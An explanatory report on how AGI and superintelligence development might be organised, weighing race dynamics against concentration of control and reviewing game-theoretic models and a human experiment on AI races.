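# How to organise the development of AGI and superintelligence: companies, joint projects, international agreements and public control

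## What is being organised, and what could go wrong?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Several companies are trying to build such systems, and governments, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about which institutions should build them and who should control them. Proposals range from stronger company boards to a treaty between rival states.

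AGI has no agreed threshold. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that estimated dates have since moved much closer, and that a few writers think AGI is already here. They suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

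A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Better systems write better code and run better experiments, so each generation arrives sooner and does more of the work of developing the next. Better chips and rising investment can add to this acceleration. Rendall and colleagues cite an estimate that the process could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They also cite sceptics, who argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change the economy.

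The loop might make a small lead decisive or almost eliminate it, and developers cannot know beforehand which will happen. If one developer is six months ahead of another and only the leader doubles its pace, after a year it will be ahead by eighteen months of ordinary progress. If both double their pace, the follower needs just three months to reach the leader's current position.

### The position in December 2026

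Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, neither model met the group's standard for its own employees when the group tried six models on real tasks from its work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

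AI now does a good deal of the research at Anthropic, the company with the most detailed public figures. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The grades deserve some caution because Claude itself studied how the company carries out each task and a separate Claude model scored the results.

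In an 11-week outside assessment, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

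It is harder to say who can overrule the builders. On paper, US federal rules are mostly voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft would have made a 90-day review mandatory. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that includes outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026) describes the accord as formalised self-regulation in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

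US officials can overrule an AI developer, at least for a time, but they do it without a settled public procedure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both off for everyone, and the public got Fable 5 back after 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to a reported security flaw that Amazon researchers found and Amazon's chief executive passed to the Treasury Secretary. It is unclear whether any third party had validated the finding. A month later, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that it approves releases. ChinaTechNews'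 *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reprints both accounts.

### Two dangers

In a race dynamic, each developer gives up safety or caution for fear that a rival will develop the technology first. This can happen even if no developer is reckless, because each may want all of them to test for longer but refuse to be the only one that does. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies acknowledged this pressure. A race between states could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues name three risks of an American race with China: the other side may win, fear of a shifting balance of power may start a conflict, and both sides may lose control of the AI. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would make the race partly a product of American expectations.

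Rivalry can also improve safety, because companies may compete to look responsible by publishing safety work or finding flaws in each other's systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that it has worked for Anthropic. He also concedes that a company's example has the most influence when that company is in the lead, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

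Control is concentrated when a few people decide what the most capable AI does, with no effective check on them. The AI may work exactly as they wish, but everyone else then depends on those wishes. *AGI and World Government*, a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, raises the possibility that a project with a large enough lead from recursive self-improvement could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. The note also lists less extreme outcomes, including one where progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

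A remedy for one danger can make the other worse. Suppose three companies are each two months behind the next, and the leader wants four more months to test a model it does not fully trust. If it waits, the second company passes it and the third draws level. If a government merges the three, the merged project can take the four months because no domestic rival is left to pass it. But before the merger, two competitors had the skill and motive to expose a company that secretly built a model to favour its owners, and customers who disliked a company's terms could go elsewhere. After the merger, outside experts have no comparable system and customers have no alternative.

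Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this trade-off in detail and adds that the gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other and China might respond to an American merger by speeding up. A single project could have internal checks or let many companies sell access to its models. But these protections would depend on policy, and a project with no competitors could drop them more easily than a company that needs them to survive. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power and, at worst, make a coup easier, but the group considers the question very uncertain.

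The trade-off between racing and concentrated control depends on more than the number of projects. Regulation might slow several companies without merging them. A handful of companies can also race while a few executives control each one, which combines both dangers and is close to the present arrangement.

### What "open" and "cooperative" can mean

People recommend openness against both dangers, but they often mean different things by it. A developer can publish its research, including the methods that make models more capable or safer. It can disclose what its systems can do and which incidents they have caused, while keeping its methods secret. Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of research are an example of such disclosure. California has a Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines its first year. A developer can also release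 an open-weight model, which means publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

Institutions can also be open. Membership is open when new companies or states can join on known terms. Decision-making is open when people outside the project can see how it decides and have some say. One kind of openness does not guarantee another. A company can publish its model weights while a single executive decides when to release them, and an international project could admit every state that accepts its rules while keeping its weights strictly secret.

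They also affect the two dangers differently. Published methods help rivals catch up, which spreads control but may intensify the race. Reports of capabilities and incidents give rivals less to copy, but the two kinds of information are hard to separate. Anthropic justified its redactions in METR's assessment by saying that the details removed "could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence outsiders most need to judge the pace of development may also be what competitors want to see.

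Cooperation also comes in degrees. Developers or states can share safety work, such as by exchanging techniques or warning each other of incidents; Amodei mentions a new incident hotline between the United States and China. They can also accept shared rules. The signatories of the White House accord did this in a weak form, since Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no binding obligations. Shared ownership goes further by giving several parties a stake in one project. Forethought's researchers discuss one precedent in a podcast on international AGI projects: Intelsat, the organisation through which many states jointly owned communications satellites. Shared ownership is distinct from shared decision-making, because a part-owner may have no vote, and a body of states may bind companies in which it owns nothing.

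### The choices in a design

Proposals for organising AGI development answer six questions, though few of them answer all six.

| Question | Some possible answers |
|---|---|
| How many projects are there? | Many competing companies; a few under licence; one national project; one international project |
| Who owns them? | Shareholders; a nonprofit; a state; a coalition of states |
| Who decides? | Executives; an independent board; a government; member states by vote; the public |
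| What do outsiders learn? | Only what the products reveal; capabilities and incidents; research methods; the weights themselves |
| How does anyone check compliance? | The developer's own reports; embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access); government or international inspectors |
| Who benefits? | Owners and paying customers; citizens of the host state; a wider group with a promised share of income, access or power |

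*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an early proposal by three of OpenAI's leaders, offered two ways to coordinate development. Major governments could set up a project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. The three leaders also wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to audit any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. They wrote that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. They did not say who would own a joint project or how it would divide its income.

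The two routes to coordination in that proposal also have quite different results. A cap on growth leaves several developers in place and depends heavily on inspection, because each gains by cheating. A joint project needs less checking among its members, but they must decide who runs it.

### What counts as evidence

No one has yet governed a superintelligence, so none of these designs has been tested directly. Formal models, many from game theory, show what follows from assumed rewards and risks. They can establish that a certain kind of competition leads to corner-cutting, but not whether real developers face those rewards. Experiments and simulation games put people in the place of rival developers or governments. The players make real and often surprising choices, but they know that the catastrophe is simulated.

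Historical cases involve real states with real stakes. Nuclear inspection is the usual example, but it fits imperfectly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. Historical comparisons are also limited because no earlier technology did its own research.

The events of 2025 and 2026 are the closest precedents, because they involve frontier developers under commercial and political pressure. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from companies with an interest in how the events are seen, or from officials who have not published their rules. The systems involved are also weaker than AGI or superintelligence would be. Anthropic could obey the June order because it ran both models itself and could switch them off. An operator might not be able to do the same with a system far more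 capable than its staff, or with one whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

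## When does competition lead developers to cut safety?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game-theoretic model lists the players, their possible choices, and the payoffs from each combination of choices. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, so even careful developers can end up in a reckless race.

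### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

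A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. The rival then wins and avoids disaster with a probability of about s − Δ, which is its expected payoff. If the rival stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the rival. The rival therefore stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety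 if Δ is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for any number of teams, because the leader need only worry about the runner-up.

With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | What a rival's safe win is worth to the loser | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

Benefit sharing, a commitment to give others part of the income, access or power that advanced AI brings, reduces the danger in this model by making it less bad to lose the race. The sharing has to be generous, as the table shows. With a lead of 0.2, the disaster risk is still 60% if losing is worth half as much as winning, and it falls to zero only when losing is worth 80% as much. With a lead of 0.1, losing would have to be worth 90% as much. Money alone may not be enough if the loser mainly fears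 domination, and a promise to share affects the race only if rivals believe it before the race ends.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging teams. But sharing technology may also shrink the leading team's lead. If it halves both the lead and the enmity, the level of safety, s = Δ/e, stays the same. Bostrom's later analysis of openness and Stafford and Trager's proposed knowledge-sharing pact both deal with this trade-off.

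### More teams and more information

The average risk also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these disaster risks for µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
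|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean a closer race and less safety. An exception occurs when capability strongly affects who wins and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

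If a team knows nothing about its position in a race, cutting precautions is sure to increase the danger but raises its average chance of winning only modestly. A leader that sees a rival just behind it has a much stronger reason to cut precautions. On this reasoning, publishing capabilities could make a race more dangerous.

But the teams in this model choose once and cannot make an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hit both. Perpetual racing is sustainable when the risk is low but not when it is high. The firms find it harder to maintain a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden from each other. Research transparency could therefore speed up developers who have no agreement but help those who have one to keep it.

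The most important assumption in the Armstrong model is that a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to a rival it bitterly hates (e = 1). A team that is about to lose to such a rival will therefore accept almost any risk of disaster for a chance of winning.

### Pledging the prize in advance

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers commit to donating a large share of any extremely large future profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the Armstrong model. Firms pledge a share τ of the prize. Each firm's "donation enmity", d, measures how much it dislikes the money going to the chosen causes. A firm with d = 0 values donating the money as much as keeping it, and a firm with d = 1 considers donating it as bad as a disaster.

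The winner gets 1 − τd from a safe win instead of 1. The gap between winning and losing also shrinks, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. Firms therefore choose their safety levels as if their enmity had fallen from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the most hostile case above, with e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, if d = 0.4, a pledge of half the prize raises the leader's safety only from 0.2 to 0.32. A pledge of about 87% brings full safety. With this larger pledge, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.65, and the runner-up's rises from 0 to about 0.52. The leader gains despite giving up most of the prize because it would probably have destroyed the prize without the pledge.

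The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm risks being the only one bound by it. Each firm has an interest in signing if it would do better with everyone bound by the clause than with no clause. If firms sign after learning each other's capabilities, at least one version of the clause meets this condition whenever d is 0.5 or less, unless the leader would have been fully safe anyway. Firms usually gain more from joining when competition is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues also find that firms that signed before learning where they stood would rarely want to withdraw afterwards.

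Bova and colleagues count this as evidence that the pledge is credible, but the evidence covers only the period before anyone has won. Afterwards the winner no longer needs the clause to restrain its rivals and gains by keeping the money. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The model also assumes a prize that firms can divide and give away. That is reasonable for profits but much less so for a military advantage, so the clause suits companies better than rival states.

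### When safety rules help and when they only slow development

The teams in the Armstrong model calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. In each of the race's many rounds, a developer can follow safety precautions, which takes time and money, or ignore them and move faster. Faster developers get a larger share of a small benefit in each round, and whoever finishes first gets a much larger prize. Developers who ignore safety may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. They may also get caught in any round and lose that round's benefit.

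The simulated developers use three strategies: always follow precautions, never follow them, or begin safely and then copy the rival's previous move. Which strategy spreads depends on how soon a developer is likely to win the final prize.

When the prize is near, it outweighs everything else. Let v be the speed of a careless developer relative to a careful one, and r the probability of a setback for a developer who is always careless. Two careless developers finish v times faster than two careful ones, but each keeps its gains only with probability 1 − r. Both would therefore do better with precautions if v(1 − r) < 1, that is, if r > 1 − 1/v.

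Safety is good for the group under that condition, but it spreads only under a stricter one. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. Its total is three times as large, and it gets the prize faster. Careful strategies therefore have the advantage only if r > 1 − 1/(3v).

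If carelessness makes a developer 50% faster, the two thresholds of danger are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is high enough that developers choose safety by themselves, so a safety rule adds little. Between 33% and 78%, regulation helps, because everyone would gain if everyone took care, but carelessness spreads. Below 33%, carelessness benefits the group as well as the individual, and a safety rule only slows development. With more than two developers, the range that needs regulation grows and the range in which safety spreads without it disappears, because at least one developer is more likely to cut safety to try to win.

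When the prize is far away, developers depend more on the benefits of each round, and careful strategies usually prevail. If the risk of a setback is also low, developers may be more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should in this case encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

Whether these thresholds make sense for AGI depends on who is harmed by a setback. In the basic model, only the careless developer is. Han and colleagues also tried sharing the setback among the racers, which did not change the results when the prize was near. But they measure social welfare as the average payoff of the developers themselves. On that measure, a 50% gain in speed can justify a 30% chance of a setback. A company might reasonably accept those odds for a product that could fail, but they are very hard to defend for a loss of control that would harm billions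 of people outside the race. Counting that harm would extend the case for regulation to much lower probabilities of disaster.

### Accelerating or holding back

Governments face a similar choice to developers, but no higher authority can impose a rule on them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, models two countries. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from risk mitigation. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

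When its rival holds back, a country that accelerates can expect to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 2. Each country's payoffs then depend on c as follows.

| Shared cost | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 3, a country does best by copying its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the difficulty is that each side must trust the other to hold back.

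In this model, mutual acceleration remains stable however large the harm becomes. This follows from the assumption that the second country to accelerate adds nothing to the danger. Once one country is racing, the harm to both is the same whether or not the other joins in, so the other has an incentive to accelerate and improve its chance of winning.

The game changes if the shared cost is 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do. Each country's payoff is then 2 if both accelerate, and 3 if it holds back while its rival accelerates. Each wants to race only if the other does not. This is the game of chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If the costs are 3 and 6, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma. Abraham and colleagues think the conditions for chicken are generally unrealistic within their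 model, but they list extra risk from a second racer among the changes that would alter it.

In a longer version of the model, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If each country keeps to a fixed strategy, mutual restraint is stable when its interim return exceeds that of accelerating alone by more than (1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]. In the example with a shared cost of 1, the expression in square brackets equals 1. The required margin is then about 0.11 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 1 if the chance is 50%. An agreement that holds while AGI is distant may therefore fail as AGI gets closer.

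Restraint may also fail earlier, since a country that accelerates alone could easily earn more from ordinary AI products. Each country can counter this by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. If AGI is far enough away, this threat makes restraint stable as long as both countries earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate. But a country can punish only the violations it detects, so Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

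*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two states that would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. In this model, repeated interaction makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation may become possible only when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology to others.

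### Can self-interest lead to a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a disaster is no worse than total defeat. In its model, a state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. If either side loses control of superintelligence, both get −C. C can be far larger than 1, so extinction can count as much worse than geopolitical defeat.

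In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing has no such risk. Racing and a lead in capability both improve a state's chance of winning, by amounts that depend on how uncertain it is whether anyone can build superintelligence.

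For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for C, which measures how bad a loss of control looks relative to how good a safe victory looks. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause is stable, but each state prefers to pause only if it expects the other to, a coordination problem like the one in the RAND model. Above about 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races, so a moratorium doesn't depend on trust.

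A smaller winner's advantage lowers both figures. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, they become roughly 0.8 and 5.9. Benefit sharing would therefore help, as it does in the Armstrong model. Greater uncertainty about whether racing will bring victory has a similar effect, because it makes a state less willing to gamble.

Suppose instead that the states are unequal, so that the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and that C is 2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The laggard races because it has no other real chance of winning. If C rises above about 3.6, the laggard pauses too, and both pausing is the only stable outcome. A clear lead can therefore make a moratorium easier to sustain than equality does, provided that the laggard also fears losing control. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in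 an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how laggards behave, using human players.

Much of this depends on the model's assumption that a pause is perfectly safe. States that pause can still build superintelligence eventually, and nothing goes wrong if they do. If a pause still left a 5% risk, and the speed gained by racing shrank accordingly, the lower threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 2. The model also includes only one decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) allows safety to improve over time, but assumes it improves at the same rate for both sides, regardless of how much either spends on safety research.

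Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They point to public letters and opinion polls, and to the international summits and government safety institutes that followed in 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Their evidence shows growing concern among researchers and the public and some response from governments, but not that any government values control highly enough to pass the thresholds. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates geopolitics.

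### Which game does the real race resemble?

Most advocates of racing accept that AGI is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing before arguing against it. The case has four premises: AGI is feasible soon, it will give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to allow complete world domination), national security depends on who gets that advantage, and rivals are racing or probably will. If all four premises are true, a government that holds back risks permanent subordination to an authoritarian state.

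Advocates of moving quickly also argue that safe AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, so every year of delay postpones those benefits. They add that safety researchers may need more capable systems to study and to use as assistants, in which case slower AI progress would slow safety research too. They also argue that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Official American bodies have adopted parts of this view. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI, and the 2025 AI Action Plan described winning the race as imperative.

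The Armstrong formula, s = Δ/e, also offers some support for the idea that a country could hurry now in order to be careful later, because a leader with a larger advantage can take more precautions. This works only if the lead comes from better talent or more computing power, since skipping precautions to gain a lead creates the danger the country hopes to avoid. The leader must also be willing to use its lead to take more precautions later.

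*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on whether speed is dangerous in itself. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk lies in a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage, responding to the general case for speed, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, with consequences that grow as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and the two may be hard to combine because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, racing gives developers a reason to hide their research from competitors.

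Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their own case by revising the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

| Payoff to one side | Advocates' view | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

A mutual race is less valuable because it increases several largely independent risks, including misuse of AGI, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would not remove these risks. Legislation and diplomacy take time however capable AI becomes. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

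Racing alone is less valuable because a decisive advantage may be out of reach. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model's weights or sabotage or attack a data centre. The winner could also lose control of its own AI, in which case nobody has the advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give a state a reliable way of destroying a rival's nuclear forces or a perfect defence against them. If Fearon is right, the winner does not take everything, because even a state that falls far behind can deter an invasion.

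Finally, they make mutual restraint more valuable because cooperation could reduce the remaining dangers. The result is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare each if they hunt alone, so neither wants to leave the hunt if the other stays.

The numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only their order matters. But the last revision is less well supported than the others, because it counts the benefits of cooperation while the paper leaves open how likely states are to cooperate. Without that revision, mutual restraint and racing alone both score 3, and even a slightly better chance of decisive advantage would restore the prisoner's dilemma. The evidence that a small lead brings domination is weak, and the danger to the winner gives both sides a reason to hold back. The case against racing is therefore strong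 where each side can see what the other is doing, but weaker elsewhere.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no AGI race between states had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier development, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in public rhetoric or available information on investment that China was pursuing such a race. American companies, by contrast, clearly compete with each other. Their situation may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, but they share a government that could change the payoffs for all of them at once.

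Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. This omission matters because leaders act on the game they believe they are in. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In a stag hunt, a government that wrongly expects its rival to race will race too, which gives its rival good reason to race.

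## How do people behave when they play out an AI race?

Formal models assume how developers choose, whereas experiments and role-playing games let people decide for themselves.

### Two companies and a £2 prize

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy".

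In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned a little money. If both chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the round, each player saw the other's move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

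Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, so nobody knew which would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner might then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers kept their small earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

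The rules give a player these expected totals, in units, for a race of average length (nine rounds).

| Player's strategy and rival's strategy | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe, against always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

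When the maximum chance of a setback is 10%, two players who play Unsafe earn slightly more than two who play Safe, so Unsafe play is not a failure to cooperate. With the higher maximums, both players would earn more if both stayed Safe. But a single Unsafe move gives a lead of half a step, which is enough to beat a rival who never responds. Even with a 90% maximum, a winner who plays Unsafe once in nine rounds faces only a 10% chance of a setback.

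### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose them to fit the results. The data supported neither. They expected more Safe play with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but after the first round players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both cases. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but they did not.

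The researchers then added the version with a 10% maximum, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when it is very low, but the comparison is weak because the three versions ran at different times and with different mixes of players. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

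The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after their planned comparisons found nothing. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with a choice when the other factors stayed the same.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy their rival's last move. In the most detailed regression, for a player who had just played Safe and whose position in the race was average, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 83% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, e^0.607 ≈ 1.83, p = 0.002). Chance alone would produce so strong a result about once in 500 times. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe move by the rival.

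The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is less secure. When both players have just played Safe, each extra step of lead goes with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). For a player who has just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler regression with a single effect of position for all situations shows no reduction in Unsafe play among players who are ahead. The rules may also explain some of what looks like fear of losing. Since only winners can suffer a setback, players who are behind and stay behind earn more from Unsafe moves at no risk.

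Players who opened with an Unsafe move were more likely to choose Unsafe later. The coefficient was 0.291 in a regression that did not control for the course of the race. It fell to 0.217 in the most detailed regression, where the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Even the response to the rival is smaller (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057) in the regression that the researchers planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as cause and effect. People were also much less predictable than theory suggests. An evolutionary model of the kind that Han and colleagues used predicts almost no Unsafe play with a 90% maximum, unless the modellers add a lot of randomness.

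### Does the experiment support cooperation?

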